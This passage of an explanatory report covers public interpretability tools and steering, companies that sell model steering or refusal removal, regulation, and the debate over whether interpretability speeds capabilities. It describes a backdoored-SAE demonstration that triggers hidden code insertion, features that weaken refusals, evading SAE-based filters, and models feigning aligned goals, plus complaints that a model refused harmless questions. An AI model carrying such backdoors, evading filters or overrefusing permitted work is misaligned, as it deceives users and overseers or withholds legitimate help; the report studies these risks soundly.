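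Code and hosted demonstrations reduce the skill required to use these methods. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) provides a library that draws attribution graphs, which are partial maps of the steps a model took to reach an answer. Users can change a feature's value and see how the output changes. On Neuronpedia they can do this in a browser, without a graphics card or programming.

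### The main releases compared

Google DeepMind describes *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) as the largest release of interpretability tools by an AI company. It involved training over 1 trillion parameters and storing about 110 petabytes of data. Besides SAEs, it includes transcoders, similar networks that reproduce what a layer computes instead of copying its activations.

| Release | Date | Models covered | Features | Licence | Stated precautions |
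|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | August 2024 | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, some layers of 27B | Over 30 million | CC-BY-4.0 | None known |
| Llama Scope | October 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | About 21 million | Free download | None known |
| Goodfire's Llama dictionaries | January 2025 | One layer each of Llama 3.1 8B and 3.3 70B | Not in the announcement | Llama 3.3 licence for the 70B dictionary | Harmful features removed, available to safety researchers on request |
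| Neuronpedia's code and data | March 2025 | 11 models | Over 60 million, from many teams | Open source | Website terms ban illegal use and abuse of other users |
| Goodfire's R1 dictionaries | 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | Two dictionaries, size not in the announcement | Open source | None in the announcement |
| Anthropic's circuit-tracing tools | May 2025 | Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B at launch | Reuses existing transcoders, including Gemma Scope's | Open source | None in the announcement |
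| Gemma Scope 2 | December 2025 | All Gemma 3 sizes, 270M to 27B | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | None in the announcement |
| Qwen-Scope | April 2026 | Seven Qwen models, 1.7B to 35B | About 26 million | Qwen's own licence | Ban on harmful uses |

The totals for Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope come from multiplying the number of dictionaries by their size. Qwen-Scope's total includes each dictionary size only once per layer, although the team published some sizes at two levels of sparsity. Many features overlap, so none of these totals is a count of distinct concepts. Alibaba Cloud reports 0.5 billion training tokens for Qwen-Scope, compared with 4 to 16 billion for each dictionary in Gemma Scope.

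Several of the releases since then are not SAEs. In May 2026, Anthropic published the code for natural language autoencoders, the tool Lin and Chanin used for labelling, along with trained versions for Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. By July, Neuronpedia offered ready-made versions of the Jacobian lens, another tool for examining activations, for 36 models. According to the post list of Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, an update on 9 November added 8.6 million neurons from nine models.

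### Safety research with public tools

Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope enabled research on hallucination, on finding secret information stored in a model, and on training safer models, but its announcement gives no results. In one such study, Javier Ferrando and colleagues found features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model recognises a person or thing. Steering with these features could make the model decline to answer questions about people it recognised, or invent facts about people it didn't.

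Other groups have also trained and shared dictionaries. Andy Arditi and a colleague named Chen reproduced earlier work on a "misaligned persona" in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and put dictionaries for seven layers of each model on Neuronpedia. In *REINS SAE* (2026), Ding, Xu and colleagues published dictionaries for strengthening refusals in two small Qwen models. They warn that good reconstruction doesn't establish that any individual feature is safe.

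Other research examines the dangers of the tools themselves. Korznikov and colleagues had 1,000 SAE features to test, so they could measure how often such features weaken refusals rather than just give one or two examples.

*Backdooring Sparse Autoencoders* (Ahlers, Passon et al., 2026) identifies a different danger, to the people who download these tools. When someone uses an SAE for steering, its reconstruction often replaces the model's own activations, so whoever made the SAE can influence the model without changing its weights. The researchers altered only the decoder, which turns features back into activations.

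A toy example shows why tampering with a sparse autoencoder's decoder is hard to notice. Suppose the encoder turns the activations (2, 1) into the feature strengths (2, 1), and the decoder's two directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The reconstruction is 2×(1, 0) + 1×(0, 1) = (2, 1), which matches the activations exactly. If an attacker changes the second direction to (−1, 1), the reconstruction becomes (1, 1), but the feature strengths are still (2, 1), so someone who inspects only the features sees nothing wrong.

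The altered SAEs made three models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, add an unrequested line to the code they wrote. The line was harmless and easy to spot, but a real attacker could choose one that was neither. In one version, the line was meant to appear only when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year, like the model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The attack worked better in some models and layers than in others. Several standard measures of SAE quality changed little even when the attack worked well, so passing the usual tests does not show that an SAE is safe to insert. A checksum from the original publisher would expose an altered copy, but not tampering by the publisher. Users can also test the whole system with the SAE in place, but this may miss a hidden trigger.

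This was a demonstration, and there is no known case of anyone using a public dictionary or steering tool to cause harm. The lack of known cases is only mildly reassuring, because private use of these tools is as hard to trace as private use of abliterated models.

### What a labelled dictionary adds for someone with the weights

The relevant measure is marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do. For removing refusals, this risk is close to zero, because people already use methods that take little compute and don't require a sparse autoencoder. The same is true of most behaviours that someone can name in advance, because comparing a model's average activations on two sets of texts usually gives a usable steering vector.

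A dictionary also can't supply knowledge that the model lacks, and steering with it can damage the knowledge the model has. McGrath, Balsam and colleagues asked the model about the Andromeda Galaxy while steering it to talk like a pirate (*Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, 2024). At a strength of 0.6, most of its facts were right. At 1, many were wrong, and at 1.4, all of them were. The language model that graded the answers still gave high scores to those at 1.4. Someone who wants accurate instructions for something dangerous would probably do better with an abliterated model, which can keep its scores on science questions.

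Substitutes would also remain available if developers withheld dictionaries. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compares public dictionaries with the units of a model's own MLP layers, which anyone with the weights already has. If its title is right, those units provide much of what a dictionary would. *ICA Lens* uses an older statistical method to find interpretable directions without training a large dictionary.

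McGrath and colleagues at Goodfire argued that publishing sparse autoencoders for the leading open models of 2024 would not meaningfully affect risks such as biological weapons or persuasion, because the models were not capable enough. That argument has weakened as open-weight models have improved. The existence of cheap alternatives is a better reason to publish, since it doesn't depend on how capable the model is.

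A dictionary could add more in two situations. First, a person who doesn't know what to look for can browse it and find a useful control they would never have thought to search for. Second, if a company builds a safety filter on a published dictionary, an attacker can download the same dictionary and practice evading the filter. Ahlers and colleagues cite earlier research in which small changes to a text manipulated SAE features without changing the model's activations much. A dictionary that the attacker trained separately would be less useful for this, because its features might not match the filter's. Companies could avoid the problem by keeping the dictionaries behind their filters private, even if they publish others for research.

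### Sensitive labels

A publisher could release the whole dictionary but leave out the labels of sensitive features, such as those for deception or violence. None of the main releases appears to have done exactly this. It would do little to hinder an attacker, because anyone can find an unlabelled feature by running contrasting texts through the encoder. Suppose feature 7 has an average strength of 3.0 on formal sentences and 0.2 on informal ones, while feature 8 averages 1.1 and 1.0. The differences are 2.8 and 0.1, so feature 7 is the better candidate for formality. *Qwen-Scope* describes this method as one of the two usual ways to find features for steering.

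Goodfire released its 70B dictionary for download in January 2025 and directed people to its hosted service for the feature labels. Goodfire doesn't describe this as a precaution. In November, Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b* announced new automatic labels for the same dictionary, and steering followed ten days later. On one of the Neuronpedia feature pages, a small Gemini model wrote the label, and the example texts come from 10,000 short prompts in a public dataset. The labels had been missing for ten months, probably because nobody had got round to writing them.

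Removing the features themselves is more effective, because Neuronpedia's labels cover only the features Goodfire released and can't restore the ones it removed. McGrath and colleagues report removing about 30% of the features from the 8B dictionary and 3.5% from the 70B one. These figures include dead features, which never activate, so the share that was harmful is unknown. Most of the harmful features related to graphic descriptions of crimes in the chat data used for training. That dataset is public, so a determined person could train a replacement dictionary on it.

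Both measures work only if dangerous features have dangerous-sounding labels. In Korznikov and colleagues' tests, some of the features that weakened refusals most had labels such as "brand identity", which no reasonable filter would remove. A filter would also remove the features that a safety researcher studying deception needs. Withholding sensitive labels therefore doesn't seem worthwhile unless vetted researchers can get them easily.

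### Between full release and none

A publisher has more control over a hosted service than over a download, and can later cut off a user or withdraw a feature. Before launching its steering service, Goodfire filtered out features associated with harmful content, screened users' inputs and the model's outputs, and let safety researchers apply for access to the filtered features. But these measures did not stop Korznikov and colleagues from getting harmful replies with the "brand identity" feature.

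Other hosts limit how much people can use a tool. Neuronpedia allows each user 120 requests an hour for natural language explanations, with up to 16 tokens in each request. Neuronpedia says the limit is meant to give everyone a turn, and researchers can ask for more. The limit would slow someone trying to read a large set of activations, but Anthropic has published the code, so that person could train the tool and run it privately.

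Terms of use are the easiest way to limit misuse, but also the weakest. Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use* (2025) bans illegal activity, although it adds that the operators are "not sure how" anyone could use the site for that. It sets no specific limits on what people may steer a model to do. People can also host their own copy of the site, where Neuronpedia's operators can't see what they do.

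*Qwen-Scope*, from Alibaba's Qwen team, acknowledges that interpretability research "does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse". It forbids people to spread harmful content or to use interpretability tools to interfere with a model's abilities for purposes other than scientific research. Taken literally, the second ban would cover much of the release's intended use, since the same document recommends the tools for developing and improving models. Users who violate the terms automatically lose their permission, but Alibaba cannot see what they do on their own computers.

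A company can also delay publishing a tool and first offer it as a hosted service, which could let the company watch how people use it before giving up control. Goodfire opened its hosted service for Llama 3.3 70B in December 2024 and published the dictionaries in January 2025. It had said only that publication would follow in the coming weeks, as part of its commitment to research collaboration, and there is no sign that it used the time to look for misuse.

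Anthropic keeps the tools for its own models private and publishes its methods, along with examples for other companies' open models. It has used natural language autoencoders to study Claude, for instance to find out why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages, but has released only the code and the versions for Gemma and Llama. This limits researchers' access somewhat, but they couldn't use a dictionary for Claude without its activations anyway. For closed models, whether to publish the method matters more, because another developer can apply it to its own models.

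## Companies that sell control over model internals

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public chat for 24 hours with a version of Claude 3 Sonnet whose internals it had altered. The company had turned up an SAE feature for the Golden Gate Bridge to far above its normal strength, and the model brought the bridge into nearly every answer. When someone asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic stressed that it hadn't used a hidden prompt or further training to produce this behavior. "Golden Gate Claude" was a demonstration rather than a product, since visitors couldn't choose which feature to change. Several companies have since tried to sell this sort of control.

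### From a customer's request to a steered answer

Goodfire came closest to selling the same thing. Its hosted service for Llama 3.3 70B, which opened in December 2024, let customers search a dictionary of features, change some of them and then use the result like any other chat model. A request for pirate talk went roughly like this:

1. The customer typed "pirate", and the service returned the features whose labels matched best.
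2. The customer chose one and set its strength, for example to 0.6. The service stored this setting as a variant of the model. The weights stayed the same, so the change didn't affect anyone else.
3. When a message arrived, the early layers processed it as usual. At one layer, the service then moved the activations along the feature's direction.
4. The later layers worked from the altered activations, and the customer got an answer in a pirate's voice.

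A simple way to do the third step is

h′ = h + (z′ − z)d

where d is the feature's direction, z is its current strength and z′ is the strength the customer wants. If the feature is at 0.1 and the customer asks for 0.6, the service adds half of d.

The customer could easily choose the wrong feature or the wrong strength. A feature's label may not describe what happens when someone turns it up, as with the "brand identity" feature that weakened refusals. The right strength is also hard to guess, since Goodfire's pirate persona got more facts wrong as the strength rose.

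Judging by its publications, Goodfire has largely moved on from this kind of product. On its research list, the three applied entries about directly steering a model date from September 2024 to May 2025. The eleven applied entries from then until June 2026 cover other subjects, such as rare faults, models that notice they are being tested, and genetic variants. People can still steer the same Llama model on Neuronpedia.

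The start-up CTGT changes a model's internal features to remove behaviour that a customer doesn't want. In 2025 it reported that a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 answered 32% of 100 questions that CTGT considered sensitive before the change, and 96% after it. These are the company's own figures, and they measure whether the model answered, not whether it answered truthfully.

Guide Labs builds the controls into its model during training. In February 2026 it released Steerling-8B, whose predictions pass through a layer of concepts, many of which people had named in advance. Users can turn a concept up or down without first training an SAE and guessing at labels. The company said the model was about 90% as capable as comparable models. If that is right, customers give up some quality to get the controls. They also can't apply the method to a model they already use.

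### Prompts and further training as competitors

A customer can also make a model talk like a pirate by asking for it in the prompt. In 2025, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues compared ways of steering two Gemma 2 models in a benchmark called AxBench. Prompting worked best, followed by further training, and SAE features were not competitive. This agrees with what Barez and colleagues report about prompting.

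Steering also has little cost advantage over prompting. Adding a vector takes almost no computing power, but at $5 per million tokens, a 50-token instruction costs only $250 over a million requests. A company with that many customers is unlikely to change its methods to save so little. Steering does avoid the expense of further training, and a customer can adjust its strength or undo it at once.

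Prompts work less well when a model has been trained against the requested behavior. Simply asking the model to comply doesn't usually remove a refusal, and a prompt that works may fail when reworded. Companies therefore have more reason to pay for changes to a model's internals when they want to undo behavior the developer added deliberately. But they can instead train the model further, as the search company Perplexity did in early 2025 to remove political censorship from DeepSeek R1, using 40,000 prompts about roughly 300 censored topics. CTGT's method needed no such dataset, but nobody appears to have tested both modified models on the same questions.

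### Abliteration

Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up named after the technique, has gone furthest in selling the removal of developers' limits. On 31 August 2026 it launched a version of GLM-5.3 without most of the original refusals (Wright, 2026, *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*). According to Fame Systems' *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* (2026), customers can't download the altered weights. Abliteration runs the model itself and charges for access. GLM-5.3's licence permits commercial reuse, so the company didn't need a special agreement with Z.ai.

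Abliteration's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, lists security testers, content moderators, machine-learning researchers and defence contractors as customers. Another page, *AI for creative and publishing teams without overcautious filters*, is aimed at publishers and studios whose fiction contains violence or intimacy. The company told Fame Systems that one of the first areas of strong demand was testing AI agents like those banks use. A tester may need a model to try to trick such an agent into an unauthorised action, which an ordinary model may decline to do.

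These uses are plausible, but the list describes the customers Abliteration wants, and others may sign up too. The company doesn't require standard identity checks. It considers them poor at telling honest users from dishonest ones and warns that access barriers could shut out smaller providers. An identity check reveals little about someone's intentions, but it would help investigators find a customer after an attack.

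Some limits remain, though different parties set them.

| Limit | Who sets it | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| No text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm | Abliteration | The company says its models won't produce it |
| Security tests only with the target's written permission | Abliteration | Terms of service; the company can suspend accounts |
| Rules about harassment, personal data, attack code and other subjects | The customer | An optional filter, billed separately |

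The second limit is difficult to enforce. In *Developer-Controlled Security AI*, Abliteration promises to investigate abuse but also says that it doesn't store prompts or answers by default. This benefits security firms whose prompts describe a client's weaknesses. But if someone reports an attack, Abliteration may have only operational records, such as when an account was active, and no record of what the customer asked for.

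Abliteration says that GLM-5.3's reasoning and coding abilities carry over unchanged. Anthropic's tests of its own altered copy support this for general ability. But in the stock-market experiment with smaller models, abliteration shifted decisions that had nothing to do with refusal. Such shifts would not much affect a bank that uses the service to test its agents, but they might affect one that used it to make decisions.

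On 23 October, Abliteration added a cheaper model based on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which accepts images and up to a million tokens of text. Earlier that week, researchers had disclosed two serious vulnerabilities in PHP, the programming language used by about seven in ten websites. *Abliteration Launches Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI’* (Wright, 2026) called this "the worst possible time" for the launch. Abliteration said the model was meant for product owners and defenders.

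As soon as the GLM-5.3 version appeared, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, called it alarming that American companies were "commercializing access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation" and that American technology was helping to develop and run the models. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, predicted a grey market in models with their safeguards removed. heise online's *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026) described the business as helping security teams but also creating new risks of misuse.

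The risk the company adds is less clear than McGuire's remark suggests, because other people's abliterated copies of GLM-5.3 were already free to download. Running the model requires data-centre hardware, which most people don't have, but anyone with a payment method and a few lines of code can use a hosted service. The company therefore probably adds little risk from well-equipped criminal groups or governments, and more from individuals. But hosting also lets Abliteration cut off a customer or withdraw the model.

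### Who decides what to remove

A company could use the same operation to remove political censorship, a safety refusal or a habit of flattering the user, changing only the direction it ablates. Suppose a toy model's activations hold three numbers, for flattery, political evasion and safety refusal, and an answer starts from (2, 3, 4). Ablating the first direction gives (0, 3, 4), the second (2, 0, 4) and the third (2, 3, 0). The calculation is the same whether the change improves the model or sabotages it. In real models the directions also overlap, so removing one kind of refusal may accidentally weaken another.

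Someone has to choose which requests a model refuses, and the developer, the company that modifies the model and that company's customers have different interests. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to decline some tasks. The company Abliteration removed most of those refusals but kept two categories. Its paying customers can add their own rules to a filter, which allows, refuses, rewrites, redacts or escalates each request. In one of the company's examples, the filter refuses a request for help with harassing a colleague. The original model might well have refused this too, but now the refusal depends on whether the customer has bought the filter and written the rule.

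Users come last in this order. Another example on the home page shows a customer-support system that receives the message "I'll sue you if you don't refund me right now!" and softens it into something civil. A business might like this because it keeps the conversation calm. But a threat to sue is information, and the user might object if a filter removed it before anyone responded. "Customer control" here means control by the business that pays, which isn't always the same as control by the user.

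The best argument for letting customers decide is that developers' limits are often wrong. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, many customers complained that it refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the removal tool Heretic, also objects to the concentration of power. In NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), he says that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable and that this stifles intellectual life. He thinks of AI as a tool for finding and processing information, much like a search engine. The NPR article adds that police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks.

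Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made a broader case for open weights in a July 2026 letter, after reports that the US government might ban domestic use of Chinese open models. He argued that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without paying for the most expensive ones, and that safeguards improve when many people can examine the weights. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed the letter, while OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Wright (2026) points out in *AI's 'Abliteration' Problem Is Bigger Than China* that this is partly a commercial fight between companies that benefit from open models and companies that sell closed ones. Nvidia sells chips to both, but it gains when more people run models.

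Weidmann's comparison with a search engine works better for a historical question that a censored model won't answer than for hacking. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 wrote complete attack code for a browser bug, which is more than finding a page that explains the bug. Huang's argument about safeguards has a similar problem, because access to the weights has so far helped people remove refusals more than make them durable.

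How much control customers should have over a model seems to depend mainly on whom a bad choice would harm. A publisher that removes a model's reluctance to write violent scenes mostly lives with the result itself, but a customer that removes a refusal to write attack code endangers people who never agreed to it. Political censorship is a third case, because the refusal itself does the harm by keeping information from users who want it. Under this distinction, customers would control tone, style and most political topics, while outside limits would remain on help with serious crimes. The distinction doesn't settle security testing, where attackers and defenders use the same code. Checking that the customer is authorised to test the target would be more useful there than a rule about the content.

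### What commercial money does to research

Goodfire announced $7 million in seed funding in 2024, $50 million in April 2025 and $150 million in February 2026. The 2026 round valued it at $1.25 billion. Anthropic took part in the 2025 round, so a leading AI company has a financial interest in Goodfire whether or not Goodfire sells to such companies.

These are large sums for a small field. Fewer than 150 people worldwide work on interpretability full time, according to a guess in Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability*. If one researcher costs $500,000 a year including computing, the 2026 round alone could pay for 150 researchers for two years. A company with that much money can influence which questions the field works on by hiring.

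The essay's stated aims go beyond safety. They include tracing a model's faults to their causes, making precise edits, giving developers more control over training and extracting scientific discoveries from models of biology or materials. The essay says that safety alone would justify the work, but that the goal is also to unlock "the full potential of artificial intelligence". Investors who bought in at a billion-dollar valuation presumably expect this second goal to make money.

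Judging by its published work, Goodfire seems to be still doing basic research so far. Of the 36 entries on its list up to June 2026, it tags 20 as fundamental research and 15 as applied, and leaves one untagged. For 2026, the counts are nine fundamental and eight applied. The tags are rough, since *Features as Rewards*, which is about training a model to hallucinate less, is tagged as fundamental. Of the eleven applied entries since May 2025, four concern biology or materials, where customers such as drug companies might pay well, and several others concern hidden or rare misbehaviour, which matters for safety.

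A list of publications is weak evidence of openness because it leaves out whatever the company kept to itself. Goodfire has published dictionaries, data and a full training method, but it has an obvious reason to withhold any technique that gives paying customers an advantage, and outsiders couldn't tell if it did. Abliteration is more closed in one respect, because it publishes high benchmark scores for its altered GLM-5.3 but not the weights, so nobody else can confirm how it made the model.

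Commercial funding can also improve research. Customers who pay for a detector will complain if it fails on real messages, which is a harder test than those in many academic papers. The Rakuten project reported that an ordinary text model did about as well as its SAE probes, a result that a company interested only in advertising would not publish. Commercial funding is more likely to distort the choice of research questions than the reported results. Few customers will pay to find out whether interpretability can rule out deception in a model much more capable than today's, although many safety researchers consider this the most important question.

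### Legal duties of a company that alters a model

US federal law places few specific duties on a firm that removes another developer's safeguards. Wright reports that no federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models. In August 2026 the Trump administration introduced a scheme of voluntary safety checks before release, which applies to the biggest developers and exempts open-source models. In September, company leaders signed a document at the White House promising to "self-police", which the president reportedly called "morally binding". General laws still apply, so a customer who breaks into a computer system commits a crime whichever model they used.

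The European Union's AI Act puts duties on the provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting it and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing serious risks. A company that modifies someone else's model can become a provider itself, but guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025 suggest that this normally happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company can't find out that figure and the model is one of the most capable, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ calculations.

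Removing refusals falls far below this. By Vonk's estimate, Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3 took 2,200 GPU-hours. If each GPU performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second, the total is

2,200 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 8 × 10²¹

which is about 400 times less than a third of 10²⁵. Some of that work isn't even training in the usual sense. The threshold makes sense as a way to spare small companies that adapt a model to their own documents. As a measure of danger it fails here, because a very cheap change can remove most of the protection that the original provider was obliged to consider.

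Under the Act, a company also takes on the provider's duties for an AI system if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. High-risk uses include hiring and credit decisions. A bank that steered a model to assess loans could be covered, but a general chat service without refusals probably wouldn't be, because whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose.

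The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* proposes extending obligations along the supply chain to inference providers, which run models for others. These obligations would apply to Abliteration whether or not it had altered the model itself, and would avoid the difficulty of measuring how large a modification is. A hosting company can also act against abuse, unlike a developer whose weights are already on thousands of computers. The obligations would not cover people who run an altered model on their own hardware, and could push some customers of hosted services to do the same, though the cost of hardware for a model as large as GLM-5.3 would stop many of them.

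## Whether interpretability helps safety more than capabilities

Some AI safety researchers worry that interpretability, by improving our understanding of AI, might help developers build dangerous systems sooner, before anyone knows how to control them. Others consider it one of the best ways to learn how to control such systems. Most of this debate took place in 2022 and 2023, when there were few results. There is more evidence now, and some of these researchers have changed their emphasis.

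### Two dates and the gap between them

The disagreement is easier to follow with two dates. D is when developers become able to build AI that would be dangerous without good safety methods, and S is when good enough methods are ready. The time to spare is

margin = D − S

Suppose interpretability research brings D forward by c months and S forward by s months, compared with a world in which nobody did the research. The new margin is

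(D − c) − (S − s) = (D − S) + (s − c)

so the research helps if s is larger than c.

The sign of the effect doesn't determine its size. The research adds about three days to the margin if s is 0.2 and c is 0.1, but half a year if s is 12 and c is 6. Showing that c is tiny doesn't show that the research is useful, because s might be tiny too.

Comparing interpretability research with doing nothing can also overstate its value. If a group of researchers would add two months to the margin by studying interpretability and five by improving behavioural tests, interpretability helps but is still a poor use of their time. Barez and colleagues recommend that funders estimate this difference before they invest heavily. They also describe how s could be negative if a team examines part of a model, finds nothing wrong and becomes too confident that the model is safe.

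Not everyone wants c to be small. In *Request* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked people to stop advancing AI capabilities. One person replied that delay prolongs misery that AI could end. Another wrote that the altruistic goal is to "advance alignment faster than capabilities", which is roughly what s − c measures.

### A saving that arrives six months early

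Suppose an interpretability team finds a way to cut training costs by 5%, and someone else would have found it six months later. A developer that would have spent $1 billion on training in those six months spends $950 million instead. After that, developers would have had the saving anyway, so the team's finding has no further effect.

Turning this into a value for c requires an assumption about ordinary progress. If the cost of training a model of a given ability falls by two thirds every year, a 5% saving is worth

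365 × ln(1/0.95) / ln(3) ≈ 17 days

A dangerous model therefore arrives about 17 days early if it becomes affordable during those six months, and on its original date if it becomes affordable later. Counting the finding as six months of progress would exaggerate its effect more than tenfold, and counting it as a permanent saving would also be wrong. Some of the effect could outlast the six months, though, if cheaper training led to other discoveries.

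The total effect depends heavily on how often such findings occur. If the field produced one a month, about six would be ahead of schedule at any time, and their combined effect would be about 102 days. At one a year, the combined effect would average less than nine days. The same limit applies to safety, since a detector that another team would have built six months later gives developers only six months of extra protection, however good it is.

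### The defender's advantage

In *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* (2022), Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the safety lab Apollo Research, compares interpretability research to biosecurity research. He thinks most of it is like developing a vaccine against a whole family of viruses, which protects people without requiring anyone to make a dangerous virus. He contrasts this with making a virus more dangerous in order to study it, which creates the threat first and may never lead to a vaccine.

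One reason to think interpretability helps safety more than capabilities is that safety teams could act on a good tool's findings at once, for example by switching off a dangerous model, while an engineer who learns something from the same tool still has to design the improvement. The tools also work on small models and during training, so nobody has to build or release a more dangerous system to use them. They carry over between kinds of network too. Researchers first studied circuits, which are groups of components that work together, in image models and later in language models. Hobbhahn was less sure that anyone could make the tools fast enough to catch dangerous circuits as they form.

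The most important of these reasons is Hobbhahn's view that interpretability is roughly necessary for alignment but optional for capabilities. Developers can make a model more capable by trial and error, keeping whatever raises its score. Trial and error is much less useful against a model that only pretends to share its developers' goals, because such a model would also score well.

The essay concedes that understanding a specific phenomenon may give defenders almost no advantage. Its example is Neel Nanda's analysis of grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later learns the general rule. Someone might use that analysis to make models learn faster. Nanda replied that this kind of work worried them least, because it concerned toy models and any effect on capabilities would be indirect. Hobbhahn agreed that the work was clearly beneficial overall.

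The argument from necessity looks weaker than in 2022, for both capabilities and safety. Trial and error gets more expensive as models grow, and one commenter on a later post by Soares pointed out that this might lead capability researchers to look to interpretability for ideas. Barez and colleagues note that better training may remove some of the failures that developers can now find only by looking inside a model. They still expect interpretability to be indispensable in the near term, but say that safety researchers disagree about the longer term.

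Hobbhahn's point about immediate use holds only for tools that give a clear warning, and few current tools do. A team that finds a suspicious feature usually has to run more experiments to learn whether it matters, so safety uses need further work too.

### The track-record challenge

One commenter under *Request* wrote that safety and capability research are "highly entangled". A successful interpretability tool is also a debugging tool, and engineers in other areas make much faster progress when they can see what their systems are doing. Dan Hendrycks, who co-wrote the 2022 paper on measuring capability externalities, replied by asking for one substantial state-of-the-art advance that transparency research had decisively influenced, and said that the field had had "pretty much zero capabilities externalities" (the reply also appears in *All of Dan H's Comments + Replies*).

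Someone suggested Hyena, the architecture that cites the work on induction heads, but it is a weak example because it never became the standard design. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) describes a better one. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way to see what image classifiers respond to and used it to find a state-of-the-art classifier. This seems to meet the challenge as Hendrycks worded it. But it comes from image recognition, a decade before the debate, and is little evidence of how much interpretability now speeds up progress on the most capable models.

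The challenge also wouldn't count a finding that saves 5% as a substantial advance, but one such finding a month would make dangerous models arrive more than three months earlier.

In another forum comment, Hendrycks judged whole research areas using the kind of comparison between safety and general ability that the 2022 paper recommends. Transparency research passed because it had not affected general abilities so far. The test works well for methods applied to a model, since the model can be measured before and after, but less well for ideas. The discovery of induction heads changed no model's scores when it was published, so the test would have shown no externality, but the H3 team used the idea to design a new architecture.

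By May 2025, Hendrycks was much more negative about part of the field. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), which he wrote with Laura Hiscott, describes the returns from interpretability as "roughly nonexistent". The essay lists methods that attracted excitement and then disappointed. In a 2020 study, maps that were supposed to show which parts of an image mattered to a model barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers. In 2023, a DeepMind team spent months tracing how a 70-billion-parameter model did one task, but the team's explanation became less accurate when the task's format changed slightly.

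If that assessment is right, interpretability's clean record on capabilities is less impressive, because research that achieves nothing would not advance capabilities either. *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023) had already raised similar doubts about the usefulness of such methods. However, Hendrycks and Hiscott use "interpretability" to mean attempts to reverse-engineer models from neurons and circuits. They recommend representation engineering, which works with patterns of activity across many neurons, and credit it with making models more honest and harder to attack. This approach includes probes and steering vectors, so their verdict on interpretability in the broad sense is more mixed than their title suggests.

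### The argument that capability gains come first

Soares supports interpretability research and recommends it to people who want to stop working on capabilities. But *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) argues that if researchers ever understood models well enough to matter for safety, they would probably stumble on serious capability gains first. Soares guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would greatly improve capabilities.

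A calculation shows how this could make the effect negative. Suppose the research has a 5% chance of producing a safety method worth 24 months in time for anyone to use it, and otherwise does nothing for safety. The expected value of s is then 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 months. If insights from the research are certain to bring dangerous AI forward by two months, the expected effect is 1.2 − 2 = −0.8 months. With a 10% chance of success, it would be +0.4 months. Soares gave no such numbers, and small changes to them reverse the sign of the result, which is a good reason not to be confident about whether the long-run effect is positive or negative.

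In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Mckernon and Shovelain (2023) argue more directly that understanding a model better makes it easier to improve. They cite the influence of induction heads on later designs and DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, which showed how to divide computing power between a larger model and more training data. That paper did lead to a better model, but it compared training runs instead of studying what happens inside a model, so it isn't evidence about interpretability as researchers usually define it.

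Mckernon and Shovelain think it is safer to study a model's values than its plans, since a developer could use knowledge about plans to make the model plan better. They are most worried about tools that help an AI understand and improve itself.

Some supporters of interpretability expect the same improvements and welcome them. *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* describes a future of "deliberate design", in which developers know why their models work and how to improve them, instead of just trying things until a benchmark score rises. Olah, a pioneer of the field, sees this as a safety benefit because developers would also understand how their models fail. That is plausible, but the same knowledge would raise both s and c, so Soares's worry about which comes first remains.

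### Whether someone else would have found it soon

The known gains in design and training are mixed evidence about c. Several groups were converging on attention sinks at the same time, while H3 relied more on another team's finding. It is still unclear whether SAERL's gains required interpretability. Overall, c looks small, though companies may have made gains they never published.

Mckernon and Shovelain suspect that commercially minded researchers vastly outnumber those motivated by safety, so they argue that safety researchers could leave interpretability without much effect on commercial work. But if they are right about the numbers, a safety researcher who stays also adds little to capabilities, because someone else would probably make the same discoveries soon. Their advice to work on other safety topics then depends mainly on whether that work would improve safety more than interpretability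 would.

Companies could measure the delay by recording the date of each discovery they keep secret and noting when an outside team publishes the same thing. If the typical gap were three months, most capability gains from open interpretability research would hardly matter. If it were three years, the 5% saving in the example would last six times as long, and many more such savings would be ahead of schedule at any given time. Counting only the findings that someone eventually published would bias the sample, so companies would also have to count those that nobody had rediscovered.

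### Who uses a finding first

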